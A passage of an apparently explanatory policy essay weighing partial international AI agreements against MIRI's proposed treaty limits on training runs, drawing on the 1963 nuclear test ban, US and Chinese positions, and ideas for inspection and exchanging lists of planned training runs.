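Supporters of limits on use can reply that training is already legal, and that refusing to sign a partial agreement would not make it illegal. A duty to declare large training runs would add a restriction without granting any new permission. Drafters could also state that nothing in the agreement recognises a right to train models of any size, and set a date for negotiating a cap.

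The 1963 nuclear test ban supports both sides. MIRI cites its exemption for underground tests as an example of working within the limits of verification. But the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued for decades. Diplomats did not finish a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. A similar delay would be too long for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Advocates of a halt are therefore right to distrust a partial agreement that sets no dates for its next steps.

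### Would insisting on training limits yield no agreement?

Sceptics of training limits think governments will refuse the monitoring these limits require. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre could veto an American company's training run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. VOA reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The sceptics say that if negotiators insist on inspectors with a veto, they may fail to secure even a written promise to keep humans in charge of missiles.

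MIRI agrees that the political will does not exist today. It has drafted a text so that governments can act quickly if opinion changes, which it thinks could happen after a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support. MIRI would also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. It warns that waiting would make a later treaty harder to verify, because chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres.

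The sceptics are probably right about what Washington would sign this year, but their objection also applies to serious limits on use. Governments have accepted promises of human control partly because nobody checks them. Inspecting a laboratory's internal use could reveal more than a declaration that a training run is about to begin. If governments refuse all monitoring, the combined agreement is left with only unverified promises and an incident channel. These might help prevent an accidental war, but they would do very little about the other three dangers.

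Governments could run a simple test of the sceptics' claim by exchanging lists of their largest planned training runs before they agree on any inspections. The lists would be incomplete, and intelligence agencies would compare them with what they already knew. If the United States and China refused even this, they would not agree to a treaty with resident inspectors for now. If they did exchange lists, they could at least discuss specific runs that were missing.
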